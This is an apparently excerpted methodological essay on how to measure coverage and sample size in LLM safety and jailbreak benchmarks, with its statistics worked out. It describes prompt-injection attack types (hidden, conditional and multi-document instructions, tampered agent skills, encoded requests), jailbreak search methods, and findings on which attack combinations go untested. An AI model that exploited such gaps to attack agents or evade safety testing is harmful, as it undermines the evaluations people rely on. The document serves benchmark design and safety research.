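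This is a good argument against weighting by attack types, but a weaker one for equal weights. Under equal weights, disrupting a service through obfuscation, which has one known attack type, counts as much as eliciting harmful output through obfuscation, which has 125. The audit has no data on how often people use these attacks or how much damage they do, so it can't justify treating the two as equal either. The weights also depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Harmful output gets a quarter of the total weight because it is one of four rows, and the paper describes its dimensions as "design choices, not natural kinds".

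The empty row and column are more informative than the 25% figure because they stay empty under any choice of weights, and a benchmark designer can see from them what to build next.

### Merging and splitting categories

Merging the audit's techniques leaves four targets, of which the benchmarks cover three, or 75%. Merging the targets instead leaves six techniques, of which the benchmarks cover five, or 83%. A one-way table would give these figures, and both are far above the 25% for the full grid.

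Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage of filled cells, although *Talk is (Not) Cheap* incorrectly states that it can only lower it. The paper's own grid provides a counterexample. Dividing the harmful-output row into HarmBench's seven hazards gives a grid of ten rows and 60 cells. HarmBench applies its text attacks to every hazard, so it fills all seven cells in each of the instructional, persuasion and obfuscation columns. It also fills at least one cell in the cross-modal column. The agent benchmarks fill two more, bringing the total to at least 24 of 60, or 40%.

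Suppose a grid has F filled cells out of N, and one of its rows has f filled cells out of k. If that row is split in two and both new rows have prompts in every column where the original did, the grid's coverage changes from F/N to (F + f)/(N + k). Coverage rises if f/k is greater than F/N, meaning that the original row was better covered than the grid as a whole.

With a minimum of one prompt per cell, coverage of the invented grid is 70%. Splitting the fraud row raises it to 76%, splitting erotic fiction lowers it to 64%, and merging role-play and fictional stories raises it to 75%. With a higher minimum, splitting the fraud row can lower coverage, because each new cell gets only some of the old cell's prompts. If the minimum is 100 and the fraud prompts divide evenly, coverage falls from 35% to 24%.

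Coverage percentages can't be compared between two benchmarks that use different taxonomies. A fair comparison would sort both sets of prompts into the same categories and apply the same rule for counting a cell as filled. Even for a single benchmark, the percentage means little unless readers know which level of the taxonomy defines the cells.

### Combinations that make little sense

Some empty cells are not worth filling. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 requests for hazardous scientific help, 500 in each of six domains: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers used a language model to sort the prompts by type of risk, using categories drawn from AI developers' usage policies. The risks are unevenly distributed across the domains, and the researchers chose to leave them that way. They argue that chemistry rarely involves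 sexual content, fraud or privacy violations, and that forcing such cases would produce "contrived prompts with limited evaluative value".

Their argument is reasonable. A benchmark author can always write a prompt to fill a cell, but a strange request about chemistry and privacy may reveal nothing about the requests people actually make. Adding it would raise the coverage figure without improving the test.

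But a combination can be rare in a benchmark without being rare in the world. For chemistry, Jiang and colleagues started from substances with the highest official ratings for both flammability and instability, and inserted them into templates for requests about topics such as bombs and fires. That process could produce few prompts about fraud, even if sensible ones exist. The researchers also tested candidate prompts on three small models and excluded those that seemed unable to draw a harmful answer. A cell could therefore be sparse because the small models refused its prompts, not because the combination makes no sense.

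*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses every combination of its 14 risk categories with its attack styles as the denominator. This may include some combinations that make little sense, but it prevents researchers from dropping a cell because it is difficult or embarrassing. They would otherwise have an incentive to do so, since removing any empty cell raises the percentage.

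An exclusion is easier to trust if an outsider can check the reason for it without looking at the prompt counts or the results. HarmBench's copyright type passes this test because a request for copyrighted text can't belong to another hazard category. Leaving out attacks on an assistant's long-term memory also passes if the assistant has none. "We couldn't find good examples" fails because it could just as well mean that the search was incomplete. Authors can reduce the problem by choosing the exclusions before they count, listing them, and reporting coverage with and without them. For the invented grid, they would report both 14 of 19 and 14 of 20.

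### Coverage of pairs when prompts have more than two labels

The number of cells grows quickly when prompts have a third label. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines 14 safety categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which makes 420 cells. The tool can generate the same number of prompts for each cell, so the grid is full by design, but every further label would multiply the number of prompts needed.

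Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every two labels from different lists to occur together in at least one test. Ugarte and colleagues offer this as an option. Their three lists contain 184 pairs: 84 of category and style, 70 of category and technique, and 30 of style and technique. As few as 84 prompts can cover all the pairs, with one prompt for each combination of category and style and the five techniques rotated so that each appears with every category and every style. This is far fewer than the 420 prompts needed for every full combination, but it leaves 336 of those combinations without a prompt.

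#### Nine prompt-injection benchmarks

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes these attacks with nine two-way labels. The labels record, for example, whether the planted instruction is visible to the user, whether it takes effect only under a stated condition, and whether it aims to change what the agent remembers. The nine labels have 512 full combinations, too many for a benchmark to cover easily, so the researchers counted pairs of label values. There are 36 ways to choose two labels and four combinations of values for each choice, which gives 144 pairs.

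Chang and colleagues found that nine benchmarks together left 19 of the 144 combinations (13%) untested. The gaps are concentrated among values that usually take more work to test, such as hidden instructions or attacks split over several documents. Of the 36 combinations made up only of these values, 15 (42%) are untested, compared with 4 of the other 108. The individual values are broadly represented across the benchmarks, so a list of the values tested would not reveal most of these gaps.

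A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily fill more cells. One of the nine, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attacks, but they all belong to four scenarios that fix the attacker's goal. Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks.

The 13% also depends on how the researchers handled encoded attacks and missing information. They treated the label for instructions that need decoding as a special case because existing attacks are easy to encode. Counting only attacks already in the benchmarks might reveal more gaps. Missing information, on the other hand, could have added gaps. StepJack, the benchmark built to test attacks split over several inputs, has too little information about the agent's actions to determine one of the other labels, so it can't fill any combination that involves that label.

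#### Counting pairs of variables instead

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, use a stricter measure from software testing, counting a pair of variables as covered only if every combination of their values occurs in the tests. In their example with four two-valued variables and four tests, two of the six pairs are covered, or 33%. Each of the other four pairs has two or three of its four combinations, so counting combinations individually would give between 16 and 20 of 24, or 67% to 83%.

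The larger example is a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software. The tests cover every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which rule produced each one.

The stricter rule lowers the prompt-injection benchmarks' coverage from 87% of combinations to between 47% and 58% of label pairs (17 to 21 of 36). In 15 of the gaps, both values are the harder ones to test. Each pair has only one such combination, so these gaps belong to 15 different pairs. The other four gaps affect at most four more pairs.

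#### Limits of pairwise coverage

Full pairwise coverage can still involve very little testing. If every combination is possible, six of the 512 full combinations are enough to cover all 144 pairs, with one attack for each. To construct these attacks, call the two values of each label 0 and 1. In the first attack, every label is 0. In the other five, each label is 1 in a different set of three attacks. Any two of these sets overlap without being identical, so every two labels take all four combinations of values across the six attacks. There are ten such sets, which is enough for nine labels.

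There is some evidence that larger combinations matter. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo on which a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had resisted every attack. They had another model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed at changing content rather than actions. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The experiment doesn't isolate the combination as the cause, because the rewritten attacks were also new to the target model, while AgentDojo had been public for some time. But it does show that the model could resist every original attack and still fail on close variants with different labels.

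### Rainbow Teaming's archive

A grid can also be the output of a search for failures. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles in a 100-cell grid called an archive, with one prompt per cell. A program repeatedly proposes a new prompt for a cell, and a judge model compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and the existing one. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

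After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, the archive had 100 prompts and a success rate of about 92%. All the cells were filled, but around eight held only the best failed attempt. The researchers usually define coverage as the percentage of cells that aren't empty, which would count those cells as filled. When they applied the method to trivia questions, they plotted empty cells, failed attempts and successes in different colours, which is much more informative than a single fill count.

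A success in a cell proves that the target can fail on that combination, but it doesn't show how often. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such a success an "existence proof". They argue that a success rate estimates a probability over a defined population of prompts, so the tested prompts have to represent that population. The prompts in an archive represent only those that beat other prompts at producing unsafe answers.

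The effect of such a contest is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If each candidate prompt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of finding at least one success among n candidates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 2,000 rounds average 20 candidates per cell. A cell would end up with a successful prompt 64% of the time if p were 5%, and 88% of the time if p were 10%. The real search is more efficient because it builds on earlier prompts and directs more attempts to the cells where it has done badly. The archive's 92% is therefore compatible with a low failure rate on ordinary prompts in the same cells.

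Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a published comparison of two attacks. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first counted the best of 392 answers per request and the second counted a single answer. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts.

An archive's prompts can fit one model so closely that they rarely work on another. Samvelyan and colleagues built archives against Mistral 7B that succeeded 96% of the time on that model, counting the best of four answers. The same prompts succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Llama 2-chat 7B, although archives built against Llama 2 itself reached 95%. Someone who tested Llama 2 only with the Mistral archives would have seen a full grid and almost no successful attacks.

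The archive's success rate can still be used for comparison if the search stays the same. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on safe responses to prompts from earlier archives, a new search of 2,000 rounds succeeded in 39% of cells, down from 92%, which is good evidence that failures had become harder for that search to find. To estimate how often the model fails in a particular cell, a tester would need new prompts chosen without regard to how the model answers them.

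## Setting a minimum and checking that a cell's prompts are distinct

An author can meet a minimum of, say, 100 prompts by writing 100 different requests or by rewording ten requests ten times each. Testing with the reworded set gives much less information about the model, so the minimum is useful only if readers know whether it counts all prompts or only distinct requests.

### The minimums that benchmarks use

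ALERT has a minimum of 100 prompts per category. Tedeschi and colleagues adopted it to ensure adequate coverage, but they give no calculation to support that number. The minimum applies to the 32 categories of the standard set, not to the 128 cells of the adversarial one. Even if it applied to the adversarial rows, a row could meet it with 100 prompts in one attack style and none in the other three. For each of its four cells to have 100 prompts, a row needs at least 400.

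Ghosh and colleagues don't explain AILuminate's quota of 1,000 prompts per hazard, but it suits their grading scale. The top grade, Excellent, allows at most 0.1% unsafe responses, or one in 1,000. In a cell of 500 prompts, one unsafe response would be 0.2%, so the cell could earn the grade only with no unsafe responses. Ghosh and colleagues mention grading by persona as a possible improvement, but they would have to double the quota to apply the same standard to each persona.

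Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose many small categories for *AIR-BENCH 2024*, mainly for breadth. They took 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and filled them with 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category. They then grouped the 314 categories into 45 broader ones and checked how many of those three earlier benchmarks covered. SALAD-Bench covered the most, with 32, while HarmBench covered 12. For 21 of the 45, at most one of the three benchmarks had any prompts. The earlier benchmarks also concentrated their prompts in a few categories, so a total score depends heavily on the harms with the most prompts.

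The 18 prompts in an AIR-Bench category are not 18 separate requests. Language models and human reviewers first produced five to ten base prompts per category, 1,873 in all, which averages six. GPT-4o then rewrote them in an uncommon dialect and with an appeal to authority, and reviewers checked that the meaning had survived. (Three versions of 1,873 prompts would make 5,619, so the published total includes 75 that this account doesn't explain.)

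If the two rewritten forms count as attack styles, AIR-Bench is a grid of 942 cells with about six prompts each, and the prompts within a cell come from different seeds. Rewording is a problem only when someone pools the three cells in a row and treats their prompts as 18 independent tests. Zeng and colleagues do draw conclusions from single rows, for example that Gemini 1.5 Pro generally refused to make automated decisions about people but was weaker on decisions about eligibility for education. That finding is based on about 18 prompts from about six seeds. The broader levels of the taxonomy have far more of both.

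| Level of the AIR-Bench taxonomy | Categories | Average prompts | Average seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 4 | 1,424 | 468 |
| Second | 16 | 356 | 117 |
| Third | 45 | 127 | 42 |
| Narrowest | 314 | 18 | 6 |

AIR-Bench's target of five to ten base prompts and the Jailbreak benchmark's 24 seeds per hazard are both smaller than ALERT's 100 prompts. But they are quotas of seeds, which have an advantage over quotas of prompts because nobody can meet them by rewording.

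### How authors fill thin cells

Tedeschi and colleagues started from Anthropic's published collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers and kept only the first message of each conversation. After they removed the harmless messages and sorted the rest by hazard, they had about 10,000 prompts, with only a few in some categories. To add prompts to those categories, they used templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills from prepared lists. A language model then paraphrased the results. This brought the standard set to about 15,000 prompts, roughly a third of them from templates.

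Templates can quickly produce many prompts. One ALERT template is a request for help with tax evasion, with blanks for the verb and the state. Two verbs and 50 states would make 100 prompts, which is the minimum. But a model that refuses the request for Ohio will probably refuse it for Iowa, so these 100 prompts are close to one test repeated 100 times. Paraphrases have the same problem because they only reword the request.

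Another template leaves the illegal activity blank, and filling that blank can produce distinct requests. An author who uses templates should therefore vary the harmful part of the request rather than an incidental detail. The prompt count doesn't show which part was varied. ALERT's published safety rates for tax crimes are consistent with a category of 328 prompts, but those prompts could come from hundreds of distinct requests or from a handful.

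MLCommons bought its prompts instead. It invited six of more than 25 candidate organisations to make full proposals, and hired three. Each supplied roughly the same number of prompts, so a cell of 500 should have about 167 from each. This is a good safeguard against one team's habits, since a supplier with a favourite phrasing can affect only about a third of the cell.

The contracts also required prompts to be new, but suppliers could write variants of a new seed as long as they were not "essentially the same prompt". That leaves a lot to judgement. A supplier short of ideas for defamation could meet the quota with many variants of a few seeds. MLCommons required suppliers to hand over the templates and explain how they had used them, so it should be able to count the seeds, but the published description of the data gives only the number of prompts.

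Ghosh and colleagues describe several quality checks, including one for diversity of meaning. Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts, or 450 to 750 in total across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. The volunteers judged whether the prompts were realistic, not whether they repeated one another. A separate analysis grouped the prompts into 13 clusters by meaning. With 12 hazards, 13 clusters can do little more than separate one hazard from another, and don't show whether the privacy prompts differ from one another.

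Variants cause another problem for a benchmark with a secret test set. If an AILuminate seed has five variants and each is randomly assigned, with equal probability, to the practice set or the official one, there is a 94% chance that both sets contain at least one. A developer who trains on the practice set would then be training on close variants of the secret prompts. Assigning each seed and all its variants to the same set would prevent this.

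### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated people who would give an equally precise result. For benchmark prompts, the formula is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts in the cell, m is the number of variants per seed, and r is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same seed. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the prompts in a cell. If it fails on one variant, its chance of failing on another variant of the same seed is 20% when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.5, and 100% when r is 1. Each prompt shares its seed with m − 1 other variants, and each of those adds r to the denominator.

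For 100 prompts made from ten seeds, with r at 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 18. Writing another ten variants of each seed would double the number of prompts but raise the effective sample size only to 19. No number of variants could raise it above 20, which is the number of seeds divided by r. Adding ten new seeds with ten variants each instead would raise it to 36.

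The table shows the effective sample size of 100 prompts for different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds × variants | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 91 | 67 | 53 |
| 20 × 5 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 × 10 | 53 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 × 20 | 34 | 10 | 6 |

An average AIR-Bench category, with 18 prompts from six seeds, would have an effective sample size of 9 if r were 0.5.

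The correlation depends on the model as well as the prompts. A model that reacts to the subject of a request will treat all its variants alike, while one that reacts to particular words may not, so the same cell can have different effective sample sizes for different models. Effective sample size also measures only precision. One hundred prompts about a single kind of fraud have an effective sample size of 100 if their results are uncorrelated, but they still cover fraud badly.

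### Shared origins in SkillSafetyBench

Benchmarks rarely publish enough detail to apply the formula, but *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does. It tests agents on ordinary tasks in which the accompanying files, including "skills" (reusable packages of instructions), have been tampered with. The benchmark has 155 cases built on 47 tasks. Nineteen of the tasks appear once, seven appear twice, and two appear 11 times each. The 12 most used tasks account for 93 cases, or 60%, because tasks that involve many files offer more places to put an attack.

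This unevenness lowers the effective sample size. Tasks have 3.3 cases on average, but the average case belongs to a task with about 5.9 cases, which is the right value of m when group sizes vary. If r were 0.5, the 155 cases would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones, compared with 72 if every task had the same number of cases. If r were 0.1, they would be equivalent to 104. The true value of r could well be low, since two cases built on the same task can involve very different attacks.

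Task sharing reduces the effective sample size less for individual rows than for the total, because most of the sharing is between rows. The benchmark has six risk domains with 25 to 27 cases each, and each domain draws on 12 to 17 tasks. The authorisation domain has the least variety, with 25 cases from 12 tasks. At r = 0.5, its effective sample size would be about 16.

Jin and colleagues also publish the number of cases by risk domain and attack class. Of the 48 cells, 22 have at least one case, six have at least ten, and the largest has 21. They deliberately balanced the domains rather than the attack classes, which range from four cases to 42. This makes sense for comparing types of failure, but most cells have too few cases to conclude much from.

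### How much rewording changes the failure rate

Variants would be redundant if a model always gave them the same kind of answer. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) found that changing a prompt's form can matter a great deal. They ran the 520 requests in AdvBench on seven open models with up to eight billion parameters, switching three components on or off: a system prompt that usually asked the model to be harmless, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and an attack. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

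One comparison used Base64 encoding for every request and changed only the system prompt. Removing the system prompt raised Llama 2's failure rate from 22.11% to 31.15% and Llama 3's from 1.53% to 6.53%, but lowered the rate for one version of Zephyr from 96.15% to 92.88%. The difference was statistically significant for four of the six models with results.

The instruction about the answer had larger and less consistent effects. With the same encoded requests, removing it lowered that Zephyr version's rate from 96.15% to zero. With a different attack, removing it lowered the same version's rate from 95% to 54% but raised another Zephyr version's from 19% to 33%. The two versions share a base model but differ in their safety training. Two models can therefore rank differently in a cell whose prompts all have the same format than in a cell with the same requests in another format.

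These experiments add or remove whole parts of a prompt, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. The failure rate for what appears to be the same Llama 2 setup also varies without explanation across three tables (22.11%, 23.07% and 24.23%), so a difference of one or two points may mean nothing. The statistical test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both come from the same 520 requests, so a paired test would have been more suitable.

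Estimating r requires the result for each request under each wording, because a change in the average rate is consistent with very different values of r. Llama 2's two rates represent 115 failures with the system prompt and 162 without it. The correlation between the two versions would be 0.79 if all 115 of those requests also failed without the system prompt, and −0.36 if none did. Zeng and colleagues publish every AIR-Bench prompt, response and score, so a reader can estimate r for 22 models by matching the three versions of each base prompt.

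Rewording is still worth doing, because a single format may give an unrepresentative rate. An author with room for 100 prompts in a cell can vary both the requests and the wording by using 100 seeds and putting each in a randomly chosen wording.

It also helps to keep the number of requests as the denominator. In another of their attacks, Machado and colleagues tried 100 random alterations of each of 520 requests, or 52,000 prompts, and kept the most harmful answer to each request. Choosing the most harmful of many answers raises the failure rate, but the sample size remains 520.

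### Dropping or merging thin categories

If a category has too few distinct prompts, an author can remove it or combine it with another. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did both in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They took 2,666 attack prompts from the MultiBreak benchmark and had GPT-4o sort them into 19 categories. They dropped two categories with fewer than 50 prompts each and merged five others, with at most 60 each, into related categories. This left 12 categories and 2,622 prompts.

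The thresholds removed only 44 of 2,666 prompts, or 1.7%. They also suited the way Helm and colleagues used the data, which was to predict how vulnerable a model is from its answers to a small number of prompts. One of their experiments drew 70 prompts at random from each harmful category, so a category of 60 would have been too small.

The same step would inflate a coverage figure. With a minimum of 61 prompts, 12 of the original 19 categories count as filled, or 63%. After the dropping and merging, all 12 remaining categories do, or 100%, although nobody has written a new prompt.

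Merging can also hide a weakness. Cannabis and tobacco are both regulated substances, so Tedeschi and colleagues could reasonably have combined them in ALERT. GPT-4's failure rate is 1% for tobacco and 18% for cannabis, but it would be 13% for the merged category. Categories are best merged when they are close in subject and models tend to fail on them at similar rates. If the failure rates are unknown, it is safer to keep the original label on each prompt so that a later reader can separate the categories again.

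Dropping a category is harder to justify than merging it with another, because dropping it removes that harm from the benchmark entirely. A category with too few prompts can stay in the grid with its count but no failure rate, so readers can see that the authors considered it but couldn't test it properly.

### Checking a cell

If the data file identifies the seed or template behind each prompt, the number of distinct identifiers in a cell is the most useful figure to report alongside its prompt count. If it doesn't, a reader can often recover the templates by replacing names, places and numbers with a placeholder, then count the distinct sentences that remain. For example, one hundred tax prompts that differ only in the state they name and which of two verbs they use would reduce to two sentences.

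That method does not catch near-duplicates such as paraphrases. A reader can find them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An ordinary computer can compare all 124,750 pairs in a 500-prompt cell in seconds. No single similarity score separates duplicates from distinct prompts in every data set, so someone has to read pairs at several scores and choose a cutoff.

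This comparison can mistake distinct prompts for duplicates. Attack prompts may share a long role-play introduction that makes unrelated requests look alike, so it is better to compare the original requests. Even then, two short requests may differ only in the one word that names a drug or weapon, and they could be worth keeping as separate tests.

**Resampling by seed**
A model's results on the prompts show how much the shared seeds matter. Suppose a cell has ten seeds with ten variants each, and the failures per seed are 10, 9, 8, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The failure rate is 30 out of 100, but 27 of the failures come from three seeds.

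To resample by seed, a program draws ten seeds at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each seed it draws. It calculates the failure rate, then repeats this a few thousand times. In this example, the standard deviation of the resulting rates is about 12.6 percentage points. Drawing 100 individual prompts instead, as if they were unrelated, gives 4.6 points. The ratio is 2.76, and its square, 7.6, estimates the denominator in the formula for effective sample size, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

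This method needs a reasonable number of seeds. With six, as in an average AIR-Bench category, the spread is a rough estimate and tends to be too small. If a model refuses every variant of all six, each resample has a failure rate of zero, so the spread is zero even if the model would fail on a seventh seed.

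## How many prompts a cell needs before its failure rate is informative

The number of prompts a cell needs depends on what the tester wants to learn from it. If a model fails on one request in ten, about 30 prompts will almost certainly expose at least one failure. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one request in a hundred takes about 300 prompts with no failures. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one can take more than 400 prompts for each model.

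### The population behind the prompts

These figures assume that a cell's prompts are independent draws from a defined population of requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests imagining that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The true failure rate is the rate over that population, and the cell's observed rate is an estimate of it. Without such an assumption, a result of 2 failures in 112 prompts describes only those prompts and gives no basis for predicting the result on another.

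A hand-written benchmark meets the assumption only loosely. Nobody has a list of every harmful request about firearms, so authors write the prompts that occur to them, borrow from older collections, and sometimes discard the prompts that models refuse. AILuminate's random draw from one pool supports conclusions about that pool, but the pool reflects three suppliers' ideas of a harmful request. Ghosh and colleagues list the choice of prompts among the main sources of uncertainty in their scores, although they expect mistakes by the judge to matter more.

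A confidence interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't widen if the prompts are unrealistic, so it is best read as the minimum uncertainty in a cell's failure rate. Shared seeds are easier to account for, because the effective sample size can replace the number of prompts in the formulas below.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the requests in the population. It answers n independent prompts safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

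1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula for repeated attempts in a Rainbow Teaming search also applies here, with n as the number of prompts in a cell. An average HarmBench cell has 18 prompts, which gives an 85% chance of exposing a weakness that affects 10% of requests, but only a 17% chance if the weakness affects 1%. For a 95% chance, a tester needs 29 prompts if the weakness affects 10% of requests, 59 if it affects 5%, and 299 if it affects 1%.

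Small cells are therefore quite useful for finding serious weaknesses, but the absence of failures in a small cell is not good evidence of safety.

### What zero failures rule out

When every response in a cell is safe, the observed failure rate is 0%, but many true rates could have produced that result. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

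upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but the smallest cells, this is close to 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3.

| Prompts (n) | Where this number occurs | Chance of a failure if the true rate is 1% | Upper bound after no failures | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Seeds in an average AIR-Bench category | 6% | 39% | 50% |
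| 10 | | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 18 | Average HarmBench cell | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| 24 | Seeds per hazard in the Jailbreak benchmark | 21% | 12% | 12.5% |
| 100 | ALERT's minimum per category | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | AILuminate cell | 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | AILuminate hazard | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent prompts with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Related prompts provide less evidence. If 100 prompts are variants of ten seeds and have an effective sample size of 18, zero failures only rules out rates above about 15%, rather than the 3% for 100 independent prompts.

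Medical researchers call the shortcut the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no adverse effects doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. Both questions apply to a clean cell, since a judge that misses unsafe answers can also produce a clean cell. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups too, using patients of a particular age or sex, who are the equivalent of a row or cell.

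The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model with no failures in 18 prompts might fail 15% of the time or never. According to the same article, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are. A benchmark author who ranked cells with no failures by their upper bounds would make a similar mistake, because the cells with the fewest prompts would always look the most dangerous.

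The 0.05 in the formula sets the confidence level at 95%, but other levels can be chosen. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a full formula over the rule of three for this reason. At 99% confidence, bounding the failure rate below 1% takes 459 prompts without a failure instead of 299. Software can also give a different limit at the same confidence level, because many functions calculate a two-sided interval, which reserves 2.5% for each end. For zero failures in 100 prompts, the exact upper limit is then 3.6% rather than 3%. Authors should state whether their interval is one-sided or two-sided.

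#### When one prompt fails

Allowing for even one failure sharply raises the number of prompts needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 473 prompts to allow for one failure and 628 to allow for two.

The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance. Suppose they plan 299 prompts, see one failure, and then add 174 more to try to pass the 473-prompt test. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the two stages 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The extra prompts are still useful, but the claim of 95% confidence is no longer correct.

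### Intervals for cells with some failures

Most published error bars use the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as if it came from a bell curve around the true one. For an observed rate q in n prompts, the 95% interval is

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

This formula works well when a cell has plenty of both safe and unsafe responses. With no failures, q and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies complete certainty after 18 prompts or even after one. With only a few failures, the lower end of the interval can fall below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

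Both problems come from using the observed rate to calculate the margin of error. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate. It keeps every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p rather than q. For k failures in n prompts, this works out as

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. The limits have no simple formula unless k is zero or equals the number of prompts, but standard statistical software calculates them.

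| Failures | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 18 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 17.6% | 0% to 18.5% |
| 1 of 24 | −3.8% to 12.2% | 0.7% to 20.2% | 0.1% to 21.1% |
| 2 of 112 | −0.7% to 4.2% | 0.5% to 6.3% | 0.2% to 6.3% |
| 12 of 20 | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% | 36.1% to 80.9% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |

The three methods give similar results for the self-harm role-play cell of the first invented grid, which has 12 failures in 20 prompts. Their results differ most when failures are rare, and safety claims usually concern low failure rates.

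A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If a model's true failure rate is 1% and a cell has 100 prompts, about 37% of samples will have no failures. The normal interval for those samples is 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. In this example, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval. Wilson is a good default for a table of many cells. The exact interval is safer when someone will use its upper limit to decide whether a model passes, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

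#### How precisely a cell can estimate a rate

A cell needs enough prompts to make the confidence interval around its failure rate usefully narrow. If a model fails on 10% of a cell's prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is 1.8% to 40% with ten prompts, 5.5% to 17% with 100, and 8.3% to 12% with 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many prompts.

A tester can rearrange the normal formula to plan how many prompts a cell needs. Estimating a rate near q within a margin of m takes about 3.84 × q(1 − q)/m² prompts. With a margin of five percentage points, that is 138 prompts for a rate of 10% and 246 for a rate of 20%. If the likely rate is unknown, 384 prompts give a margin of about five points or less at any rate. That margin is too wide for a rate of 1%, so a tester who expects rates that low should plan around an upper bound instead.

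### The dispute about error bars in model evaluations

Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote his paper because developers usually published benchmark scores without a measure of uncertainty. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to each score. For independent questions, he bases the standard error on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. He adds a correction for related groups of questions and considers resampling unnecessary in simple cases.

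Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals made by resampling the questions also missed it too often. The same problems appeared in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some CLT intervals had no width and others extended beyond 0% or 100%.

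For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. For k failures in n prompts, this gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. They find the exact interval wider than necessary. That is a reasonable objection when estimating a rate, but less so when setting a safety limit, because a slightly cautious bound does little harm.

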